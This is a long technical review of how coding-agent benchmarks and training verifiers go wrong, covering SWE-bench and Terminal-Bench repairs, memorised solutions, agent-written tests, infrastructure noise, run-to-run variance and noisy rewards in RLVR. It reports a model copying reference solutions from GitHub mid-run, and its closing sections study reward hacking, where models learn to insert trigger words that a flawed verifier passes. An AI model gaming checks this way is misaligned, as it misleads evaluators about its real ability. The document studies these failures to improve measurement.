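The repaired and discarded tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, but that isn't an estimate of how many were broken. In 223 of them, the only specific repair was to grading files, such as a script that ran far more tests than necessary. Many others gained a short sentence of instructions. The engineers also left 43 of the 200 tasks flagged in the last round of audits unchanged.

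When a task's instructions left out a requirement that its test checked, Dan and colleagues added the requirement rather than loosen the test. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then had to solve the new version from its text alone. For example, a task from the security scanner vuls involves listing the applications on a Mac. Agents that followed the instructions reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". Once the instructions mentioned removing the ending, all five systems in a comparison solved the task, which no system had done before. When the tests themselves were at fault, the engineers usually discarded the task, so they lost many tasks whose tests covered too little.

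On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solves 87.2%. So nearly every task can be passed with a correct solution. The scores don't measure how often wrong solutions would pass. They aren't comparable with the old scores, because clearer instructions also make some tasks easier.

Another group had already published a different repair, SWE-Bench Pro Verified. According to Aggarwal and Hu, that group collected 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them, including 75 with overly narrow tests. The same kinds of fault occur in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The benchmark's maintainers released the accepted repairs as version 2.1.

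### Memorised solutions

If a model has seen a task's solution in training, it may know details that the instructions leave out. Researchers call this contamination. It is hard to avoid in benchmarks made from public code, because AI companies train models on the same projects.

One Django task in SWE-bench Verified requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that such a parameter might have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. It had apparently learned this from the 4.1 release notes. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

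Suppose two models can each write a correct fix for 90% of the tasks in a 100-task benchmark. In 20 of those tasks, the tests also require a detail that the task description leaves out. If the first model never guesses the detail, it passes 90% of the other 80 tasks and scores 72. If the second has memorized the detail for half of the 20, it passes nine more and scores 81. The nine-point gap comes entirely from memorization.

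A pass that depends on memory isn't evidence of how the model would do on a new bug, though the patch may well be correct, in which case the pass isn't a false positive. Strict tests make memory a bigger problem, because they pass a model that recalls the original patch and fail one that solves the problem in its own way.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the benchmark's tasks for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 knew the answers, so OpenAI had another model check that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced details of some original solutions. GPT-5.2 gave the exact code change for one task after seeing a fragment of its description, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for another task given only its ID number. These examples show that the models had seen some solutions, but they don't show how many of the models' passes depended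 on that.

When an agent unexpectedly passes a test that requires a detail missing from the issue, it may have remembered the detail, but Aggarwal and Hu point out that it could also have guessed it or inferred it from the repository. They suggest asking models for the missing details with and without access to the code, then comparing models released at different times. If a model names an arbitrary detail when given only the issue, memory is by far the most likely explanation.

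The agent may also look up the answer during the run. Before Dan and colleagues blocked network access, a leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub in 351 tasks that it solved, and it solved only 237 of those tasks without GitHub. Blocking the network doesn't affect what a model memorised in training, so the repaired benchmark may still favour models trained on its solutions.

### When code and test share a misreading

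Outside benchmarks, an agent often writes its own tests. It can then read the test as well as the code, but it may have misunderstood the task before writing either. Suppose the instructions are to give a 10% discount to customers who have subscribed for more than a year, and the agent takes this to include customers who have subscribed for exactly a year:

```python
def discount(months):
    return 0.10 if months >= 12 else 0

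def test_discount():
    assert discount(11) == 0
    assert discount(12) == 0.10
    assert discount(13) == 0.10
```

The code is wrong, because a customer at exactly 12 months should pay full price. The test checks both sides of the boundary but still passes, because its second check makes the same mistake. It would have failed if the agent had typed 21 instead of 12 in the code. A test written by the author of the code can catch slips like that, but it is much worse at catching errors that come from misreading the requirement.

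Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 60 are correct, 20 contain a slip and 20 rest on a misreading. Tests based on the agent's own reading reject the slips and accept the other 80, so a patch that passes is correct 75% of the time. Now suppose a different person writes the tests and makes the same misreading in a fifth of cases, independently of the agent. These tests accept 48 of the correct patches and four of the misread ones, so a patch that passes is correct 92% of the time. They also reject 12 correct patches, but someone who investigates those failures would discover that the two readings differ.

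Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how seeing faulty code affects the tests a model writes afterward. They used five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and collected programs with bugs that most of the reference tests missed. A model wrote tests either in a fresh session from the task description alone, or later in the conversation that contained the faulty program. A test counted as catching the bug only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. The tests caught about 25% of the bugs when the model hadn't seen the code and 14% when it had.

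The tests ran nearly all the lines of code either way, so the difference probably came from their expected results. Instructions to reason step by step didn't close the gap. When a model had the code, adding the task description improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points on average, which suggests the model took the expected results mainly from the code. Even without the code, the models missed about three quarters of the bugs. The researchers had picked hard-to-find bugs, but a model that misreads a description once may misread it again in a fresh session.

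Some test-generation tools make the problem worse by discarding any test that fails on the current code. As the survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) points out, this can remove tests that would have exposed a bug.

### More tests or better information

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, compared more tests with better information about the task. Two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote short programs from brief descriptions that left out some of the required behaviour, and 30 of their 48 programs had bugs. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests for all the programs under different conditions:

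| What the test writer had | Buggy programs caught |
|---|---|
| The brief description | 0 of 30 |
| The same description, with twice as many tests | 3 of 30 |
| The description and a prompt to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 of 30 |
| The description and a full specification in one paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| The description and the specification as separate rules | 30 of 30 |

Information clearly mattered more than the number of tests. But the comparison counted failures on a hidden test suite as bugs, and that suite checked behaviour that the brief descriptions didn't mention. Some of the failures therefore came from the same kind of unstated requirement that makes benchmark tests too strict. An agent can't discover such a requirement by writing more tests, so it has to ask the user or find documentation.

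Without the rules, the test writer sometimes made up its own. One program converted positive whole numbers into spreadsheet column names, such as 1 into A. The specification didn't cover 0, and the reference program returned an empty string for it, but three independently written sets of tests expected an error. In an experiment on this and two similar tasks, tests written without the rules rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while tests written with them never did. An agent that trusted such a test would change working code to pass it.

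### Agent-written tests in open-source projects

*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared 179,732 test files from pull requests by agents with 24,941 from pull requests by people. A script searched the Python code for certain patterns without running any tests. The figures for agents below come from a random sample of 24,941 of the agents' files.

| Measure | People | Agents |
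|---|---|---|
| Recognised checks classed as strong, such as comparison with an exact value | 88.1% | 85.4% |
| Average variety of edge cases, such as zero or an empty list | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Average number of patterns that can make a test flaky | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The evidence that agents test more edge cases but write less stable tests is weaker than the number of files suggests. The script didn't recognise checks written as a plain `assert`, a very common style in Python, and found checks in only 7% of the files written by people and 16% of those written by agents. The researchers concede that this invalidates a direct comparison of how strong the checks are. The last row counts suspicious code, such as code that reads a file or the clock, which often causes no trouble.

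None of these measures shows whether a test's expected value is correct. In the discount example, the expected value in `assert discount(12) == 0.10` is wrong, but a human reader would call it a strong test of an edge case because it checks for an exact value at a boundary.

### Whether writing tests helps the agent

In the largest experiment on this question, writing new test files made little difference to how many tasks agents solved. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With the usual prompt, GPT-5.2 created test files in 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Differences between models could have many causes, so the researchers also changed the prompt for four models and compared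 each model's results across prompts.

| Model | Instruction | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a new test file | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a new test file | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

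None of the differences in solved tasks was statistically significant, but this doesn't rule out an effect. The results for Kimi K2 Thinking are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. GPT-5.2's total was unchanged because it solved 27 new tasks and no longer solved 27 others.

All the agents in the experiment could still run the project's existing tests or try out code without saving it in a file, so the experiment didn't compare testing with no testing. The benchmark's faults also make an improvement harder to detect, because a better patch still fails if the hidden test requires an arbitrary name.

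When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for a task it went on to solve, they contained on average about 20 statements that printed a value and only five that checked one. The agent was mostly using the files to see what the program did, so many of them weren't really tests. Printing a value doesn't require the agent to commit to an expected result in advance, but the agent still has to recognise a wrong value when it sees one.

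Other experiments found larger benefits. In Haeri and Ghelichi's study, 38% of the programs were correct at first. This rose to 60% after a round of repairs based on tests of invalid inputs and edge cases, and to 100% when the tests were based on the full rules. *REAgent* (2026), a system that writes requirements and tests before fixing an issue, also solved more tasks, even though many of its tests were imperfect. In these two studies, either the tasks left more room for tests to add useful information, or the systems gave the agent a clearer statement of what the code should do. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent already has a large set of tests written by the project's programmers.

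Running tests at the right time may matter more than writing new ones. In runs of three open models on the repaired SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that agents that ran tests after their last edit had about twice the odds of solving the task. The comparison controlled for run length, programming language and agent program, but not for every difference between runs. For example, being lost or short of time may cause an agent both to skip the final test run and to fail the task.

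## How benchmark scores change with the machine and the run

Two teams can test the same model on the same tasks and get different scores, even if every test is sound. An agent installs packages, runs programs and waits for results under a time limit. Its score therefore depends on the model, the agent program around it, the machine and any software downloaded during the run.

### What goes into a score

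When an agent fails a task to speed up a slow program, the benchmark records the same failure whatever the cause. The model may have chosen a poor method, the agent program may have cut off an important error message, the machine may have run out of memory, or a package may have changed since the benchmark's release.

The agent program, or harness, can change benchmark scores substantially. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, 20 models had results with at least three harnesses, and *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports a median gap of 13.6 points between a model's best and worst scores. In a more controlled comparison, *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined four models with four harnesses and found that the best harness depended on the model and the benchmark. But in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three models ranked in the same order under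 three harness settings, and the harness mainly affected how much results varied between runs.

Some of these gaps come from differences in speed. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher on the repaired Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Codex than in another agent program, Terminus-2. Extending the time limits 32-fold removed most of the gap. The paper also reports that outside software or websites had changed in 12 of the 28 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks that needed repair. An agent could fail such a task with work that would have passed earlier.

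### How a brief spike ends a run

Benchmarks usually run each task in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and its own share of the machine. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, a memory request guarantees a container that much memory, and a memory limit sets the most it may use (Kubernetes, *Assign Memory Resources to Containers and Pods*). Linux can slow down a container that uses too much processor time, but under its older memory controls it can only kill a container that exceeds its memory limit (Kubernetes, 2021).

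Suppose a task specifies 2 GB of memory, and an evaluator sets both the container's guaranteed memory and its limit to 2 GB. The agent uses 1.7 GB for ten minutes, then 2.1 GB for half a second while a package unpacks. Linux kills the container, and the benchmark records a failure. With the same guarantee and a 4 GB limit, the run would have continued.

### Anthropic's memory experiment

Anthropic found that its own Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. It had guaranteed each container the resources in the task's specification and allowed no more, while the leaderboard's provider let containers exceed the specification briefly. On Anthropic's machines, up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

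For Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), published in February, the company ran one Claude model under six resource settings, with the same agent program and tasks each time. Three of the settings show the pattern:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the specification | 5.8% | |
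| Three times the specification | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within the noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising resources to as much as three times the specification mostly removed noise. The error rate fell by 3.7 percentage points, but the change in success rate could have been chance (p = 0.40). Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.

Beyond that point, the tasks became easier. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer crashed had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest must have come from runs in which the agent could now do something that was impossible before. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written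 any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which takes far less memory. Which model does better can therefore depend on the limit.

Anthropic recommends giving each task a separate guarantee and limit, and setting the limit so that scores at the two differ by no more than the noise. A limit of three times the guarantee met this condition on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but other benchmarks may need a different multiple. A p-value of 0.40 doesn't rule out a small real gain below that limit. The effect went in the same direction in Anthropic's other models, but Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested models from other companies.

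The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 tasks with ten runs each, increasing memory to five times the baseline raised the score by 1.54 points.

### New limits for Terminal-Bench

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since changed its limits twice. For version 2.1, they made sure each repaired task had at least 1.5 times the resources its reference solution and tests used. Anthropic's factor of three is compatible with this because it multiplies the written specification, which for some tasks was too low even for the reference solution.

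Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0, released in August 2026. The team ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then looked for reasonable settings that left the results unchanged. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely reach. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or outputs that exceed the model's length limit.

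The team also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, so a change in an agent's score between the two versions can't be credited to the new limits alone. A drawback of generous limits is that the score no longer rewards an agent for working quickly or with little memory. When the maintainers change time or memory limits, they now raise the main version number so users know to run their agents again. When they change only the tests, users can regrade saved work.

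### Different scores from identical runs

Scores vary even when nobody changes the setup. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two agent programs and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

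At temperature 0, a model should always choose the most probable next word, but the scores varied about as much as before. Tiny rounding differences on the servers can change which word is most probable, and later steps build on that change. In one pair of these runs, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) about a Django bug. It then searched a single file in one run and put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

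The run-to-run standard deviation of a score depends on how unpredictable the agent is on individual tasks. If it solves task i with probability pᵢ, and attempts are independent, the standard deviation over N tasks is

σ = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / N

If an agent had a 50% chance of solving each of 500 tasks, its score would have a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points across runs. If it always solved the same 250 tasks instead, its average score would be the same but the standard deviation would be zero. The median standard deviation in the experiment was 1.5 points. The models tested were much weaker than today's best, and an agent that reliably solves nearly every task should vary less.

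### A confidence interval for a gap

Suppose agent A scores 66% on 500 tasks and agent B scores 64%, both with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If each agent has n independent runs, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap is

2 ± 1.96 × 1.5 × √(2/n)

With one run each, the interval is −2.2 to 6.2 points, so B may well be the better agent. This interval applies only to these 500 tasks. To predict the gap on new tasks of the same kind, we must also account for the choice of tasks, since A may do well on some and B on others. The last column of the table uses an invented standard deviation of 30 percentage points for how much A's advantage in success probability varies between tasks.

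| Runs per agent | Interval for the same 500 tasks | Interval for similar new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.2 to 6.2 | −2.9 to 6.9 |
| 3 | −0.4 to 4.4 | −1.6 to 5.6 |
| 9 | 0.6 to 3.4 | −1.0 to 5.0 |
| 36 | 1.3 to 2.7 | −0.7 to 4.7 |

After nine runs, A is very probably better on these tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues likewise calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points takes about nine runs per agent, and that a 1-point gap takes 36. Showing that A is better on new tasks would require more tasks, because even with unlimited runs the range in the last column would never become narrower than about −0.6 to 4.6, which includes zero.

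In real benchmarks, the choice of tasks can add more uncertainty to a score than variation between runs. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran seven models five times on 100 tasks. The choice of tasks added uncertainty of ±3.3 to ±5.5 points, compared with ±0.4 to ±1.9 from variation between runs. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 short programming problems and calculated that repeating the runs could narrow their confidence intervals by at most 23%.

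Repeated runs also leave systematic errors in place, such as a container that is too small for one agent's usual method.

### Grading the same patches again

Scores may vary between runs because the agent writes a different patch or because the grading gives a different verdict on the same patch. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) kept the patches fixed and repeated only the grading in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*. Their two October 2026 studies found few changes in the verdicts.

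The first study tested the offline option in the original SWE-bench Pro grader. Grading offline prevents the grader from downloading packages that have changed since the benchmark's release, but it may also make the grader reject a correct patch that needs a package it doesn't have. The researchers collected patches that the official grader had accepted and graded them with and without simulated access to packages. They could evaluate 281 patches, but the two setups differed only for the 59 written in Go. The offline grader rejected none of those 59.

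Zero rejections in 59 patches doesn't show that the true rejection rate is zero. If the offline grader rejected 4.95% of such patches, 59 independent patches would still have a 5% chance of all passing. The researchers had wanted to test for a rate of 3%, and ruling that out would have taken 99 independent patches without a rejection. The 59 patches also came from only 25 tasks, so they may not be independent. The researchers excluded tasks whose reference patch failed offline, including one task whose package downloads failed. A follow-up on 63 more Go tasks was inconclusive because a reference patch crashed in one of the control runs.

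The second study used the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly modifies its own coding agent and uses SWE-bench scores to compare the versions. Ding and colleagues repeated 1,929 of its recorded evaluations, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor. With four processors, the three verdicts disagreed in only two evaluations, both on the same task. In another 23 evaluations, all six new verdicts differed from the recorded one. Some of these evaluations included tests that needed a website the isolated containers couldn't reach, and for others the benchmark had since revised its list of required tests.

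The system's recorded choice of best agent did not change. That agent had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, and the mixed verdicts narrowed the lead by one task at most. The researchers point out that they knew of this wide margin beforehand, so the result is not evidence about close decisions. They also kept the search history fixed. In a live search, one different verdict early on could have led the system to develop another version of its agent.

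Regrading the same patches changed very little, so the contrast with Bjarnason and colleagues suggests that most run-to-run variation on SWE-bench Verified comes from agents writing different patches. The Darwin Gödel Machine's choice is therefore less certain than the second study suggests. If its agents varied as much per task as those in the 60,000 attempts, the 95% interval for the 6.5-point lead would run from about 0 to 13 points. To test the choice fully, the researchers would have to rerun both the agents and the tests.

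The second study doesn't contradict Anthropic's results either, because Ding and colleagues limited the processor only after the patch was finished. Anthropic changed the resources available while the agent worked, which affected what it could write.

### Caches built from the reference patch

Ding and colleagues also found cases in which a change to the grader made it reject correct patches. An offline grader needs a cache, a stored copy of the packages a program uses. One way to build the cache is to apply the reference patch and save every package version the program then needs. The reference patch will pass, but a correct patch that uses another package version can't be built, so the grader gives it the same verdict as a wrong patch.

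The researchers picked 11 tasks in which the reference patch changes a Go package, and reconstructed the cache that a tool for training coding agents would use. The reference patch passed on all 11. Of 15 other patches that the official grader had accepted, six failed every run with this cache, but all six passed once the researchers added the packages they needed. On one task from flipt, patches from three models used a package for comparing version numbers, but the cache didn't contain the versions they used.

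The researchers chose 15 tasks where this problem was likely, so six of 15 isn't an estimate of how often it happens in general. On five other tasks with a package change, chosen without regard to this problem, they saw no such rejections. The six cases do show that confirming the reference patch passes isn't enough to validate an offline grader. The cache can make a solution fail because it differs from the reference, as can a test that requires a function name the task never states. Grading accepted alternatives as well would have exposed the problem with little extra effort. Supplying each patch's own packages is a promising fix, though the researchers haven't yet shown that wrong patches would still fail.

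### When noise changes a decision

A change in scores alters a ranking only if some agents' scores change more than others', by enough to close the gap between them. If extra memory raises every score by six points, the order stays the same, but if it helps only the agents that install large packages, one of them may overtake an agent that used to score higher.

*Benchmarks as Software* compared 19 agents on Terminal-Bench before and after the version 2.1 repairs. Individual scores moved by up to 12 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code climbed three places. The overall order changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. The repairs might therefore have changed someone's choice between two neighbouring agents on the list, but not a decision to avoid the weakest ones.

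In October 2026, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.8% ± 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 61.8% ± 2.9, where the margins reflect run-to-run variation. If these are 95% intervals from independent runs, the gap is 3.0 ± 4.2 points, so a new set of runs could plausibly reverse the order. GPT-6 Sol scored 49.4% ± 3.2. On the same assumption, it trailed Opus 5.5 by 15.4 ± 4.5 points, which is too much for run-to-run variation to explain. But part of that gap may come from the agent program, because GPT-6 Sol ran in Codex and the two Claude models ran in Claude Code.

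A shift that affects all agents equally can still change a decision that depends on a fixed threshold. If a company deploys any agent that scores above 60%, six extra points can turn a rejection into an approval. The shift can also mislead a company that compares its own result with a score a rival measured on machines with more resources, because only the rival's score includes the extra points. Anthropic therefore advises being sceptical of leads of less than three points until both sides have published and matched their setups.

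## What training on wrong verdicts teaches a model

A wrong verdict in training changes the model itself, rather than just misleading people who read a leaderboard. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on a verifier's scores for the model's own attempts, without showing it correct solutions. If the verifier accepts attempts that rely on a bad habit, the model may carry that habit into every later task.

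Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of wrong verdicts in training and concluded that the pattern of the errors matters more than their frequency. Some models learn almost normally when a fifth of the verdicts are wrong at random, but a much rarer error can ruin training if the model can learn to cause it.

### From a verdict to a change in the model

The best-known training method for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek made popular with its R1 model. It repeats four steps:

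1. The model writes a group of answers to the same task, often 8 or 16.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward r, which in the simplest case is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training program calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the rest of the group.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

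The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If every answer gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

Suppose the model writes four answers, of which A and B are right and C and D are wrong. The table shows each answer's advantage under different verdicts.

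| Verdicts | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C passes by mistake | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| B fails by mistake | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| C and D pass by mistake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With correct verdicts, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. If C passes by mistake, all four advantages change. The mean rises to 0.75 and the standard deviation falls to 0.43, so A, B and C each get an advantage of 0.25/0.43, or about +0.58. Compared with training on correct verdicts, this encourages A and B less, penalizes D more, and encourages C as much as the right answers.

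A false positive does the most damage in a group with no right answers. If all four answers were wrong and only C passed, C would get an advantage of +1.73, and training would encourage only that wrong answer.

### The signal that random errors leave

Let ρ⁺ be the probability that a wrong answer passes and ρ⁻ the probability that a right answer fails. Suppose that these probabilities are the same for every answer, whatever it looks like. A wrong answer then earns ρ⁺ on average, and a right answer earns 1 − ρ⁻. If truth is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both:

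E[reward | truth] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × truth

E stands for the average over the verifier's random errors. Every answer's reward includes the term ρ⁺, so the term cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. This leaves the factor J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, the average difference in reward between a right answer and a wrong one. The test suite in the first section, which passes 95% of right patches and 30% of wrong ones, has a J of 0.65.

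Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use J to predict how a model's accuracy changes during training. If p is the share of its answers to a task that are wrong, then in the simplest version of their theory

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive between p = 0 and p = 1, so the sign of J decides the direction. When J is above zero, wrong answers gradually die out, and random errors only make this slower. When J is zero, the verdicts carry no information and the model drifts. When J is below zero, wrong answers earn more than right ones on average and take over. The formula also gives no change at p = 1, because a model that never solves a task produces no right answers for training to encourage.

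To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems while randomly corrupting the verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt.

| Wrong answers that pass | Right answers that fail | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
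| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction well. In theory, every run with a positive J should also eventually reach the same accuracy, but the experiment can't confirm this. Training stopped after two passes through the problems, when the noisy runs with a positive J were still 2 to 6 points behind the clean run.

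### Limits of the prediction

Two of the runs had the same J of 0.3, but the one with false negatives ended 1.4 points ahead of the one with false positives. Normalisation, the division by the standard deviation, may explain part of this. If the model has a 12.8% chance of being right on every task and writes eight answers per group, a right answer's advantage exceeds a wrong answer's by about 0.75 on average with the false negatives. The gap is only about 0.60 with the false positives, because so many wrong answers also pass.

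GRPO also uses clipping, which limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. Once a word in an encouraged answer has become, say, 28% more likely than it was when the model wrote it, further increases bring no benefit. A similar limit applies to discouraged answers. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, show why this complicates the prediction. A reversed verdict changes an advantage from positive to negative, but clipping caps increases in a word's probability when the advantage is positive and decreases when it is negative. Correct and reversed verdicts therefore don't cancel exactly, even when each occurs half the time. Rad and colleagues' formula avoids the problem by assuming that each update is very small.

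Many developers add a penalty during training for moving too far from the original model. According to Rad and colleagues' theory, this penalty stops the model from improving before it has eliminated all its wrong answers, and improvement stops earlier when J is lower. Random errors in the verdicts then reduce the final accuracy as well as the speed of learning.

The effect of wrong verdicts also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed verdicts, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning. In another experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the maths benchmark MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. J was zero, so the theory predicted no improvement. Other model families gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers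 still disagree about why Qwen improved, but possible explanations include a side effect of clipping and the presence of the benchmark's problems in the model's earlier training data.

### Errors in single verdicts and in whole groups

Plesner and colleagues tested whether the damage from a given rate of wrong verdicts depends on how the errors are distributed. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the benchmark MBPP, with 16 answers per group. An answer's reward was usually the share of the problem's three tests that it passed. In one set of experiments, they picked groups at random and reversed every test result in them. The table shows the model's average reward late in training on 90 other problems, scored with correct verdicts.

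| Groups with reversed verdicts | Average reward | Difference from clean training in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to 1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to 1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to 0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to 0.3) |

When up to 20% of verdicts are wrong, the measured losses are negligible, but the intervals show that the true loss could be about 3 points. The intervals also cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, so they may understate the uncertainty about new problems. At 50%, the four runs' scores differed so much that the interval extends beyond any possible score.

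Reversing every verdict in a group flips the sign of every advantage, but the effect is mild because the researchers redrew the errors each time the model trained on a problem. At a 10% error rate, nine updates in ten are correct and one is reversed, which leaves 80% of the signal on average.

Errors in single verdicts can do more harm than reversing a whole group's verdicts because they also mix up the ranking within the group. Suppose 15 of 16 answers are right. With correct verdicts, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −3.87. If the verifier reverses the whole group 10% of the time, the wrong answer's average advantage is −3.10. If it reverses each verdict independently 10% of the time, that average is only −2.28, because some right answers fail too and the wrong one no longer stands out. J is 0.8 in both cases.

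In the experiments, errors lowered scores more when they affected all the tests of single answers than when they affected whole groups. With a 10% error rate, Qwen3 8B's best score averaged 0.864 with single-answer errors and 0.891 with whole-group errors, compared with 0.900 without errors. GLM4 9B showed a similar gap. This is weak evidence, because the researchers ran the single-answer condition only twice for Qwen3 and once for GLM4.

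Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. Both judges approved more than 90% of the code that passed the tests, but a larger share of the small judge's approvals were wrong. The model may have learned to write code that the small judge would approve instead of better code, but one run with each judge isn't enough to establish that.

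### False positives that a model can learn to trigger

Real verifiers' errors are rarely purely random. The audits of SWE-bench tasks, for example, found tests that give the same wrong verdict every time. Such an error depends on some feature of the answer, and training can make that feature more or less common.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these perfectly, so the researchers could start with a perfect verifier and add one known error at a time. They trained two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Training with the perfect verifier raised the share of sums the models solved from about 20% to 90%.

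| Error added to the verifier | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| It makes moderate random errors | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| It fails right answers that contain a common formatting symbol | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| It passes wrong answers that are close to the true value | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| It passes any answer that contains the word "Certainly" | Accuracy stops rising too early |
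| It passes any answer that contains the word "python" | Accuracy falls to almost zero |

Gupta and Joshi give final accuracies of 85.6% with the perfect verifier, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error.

A model finds such a trigger through trial and error. At the start, a genuine attempt at the task passes about 20% of the time, but any answer containing the trigger word always passes. Answers with the word therefore get higher advantages on average, so training makes them more common and the verifier's error rate rises. If 5% of the wrong answers contain the word at first, ρ⁺ is 0.05 and J is 0.95, which looks excellent. Once every answer contains the word, ρ⁺ is 1 and J is 0. The rate of random errors doesn't rise in this way, because nothing the model writes makes them more likely.

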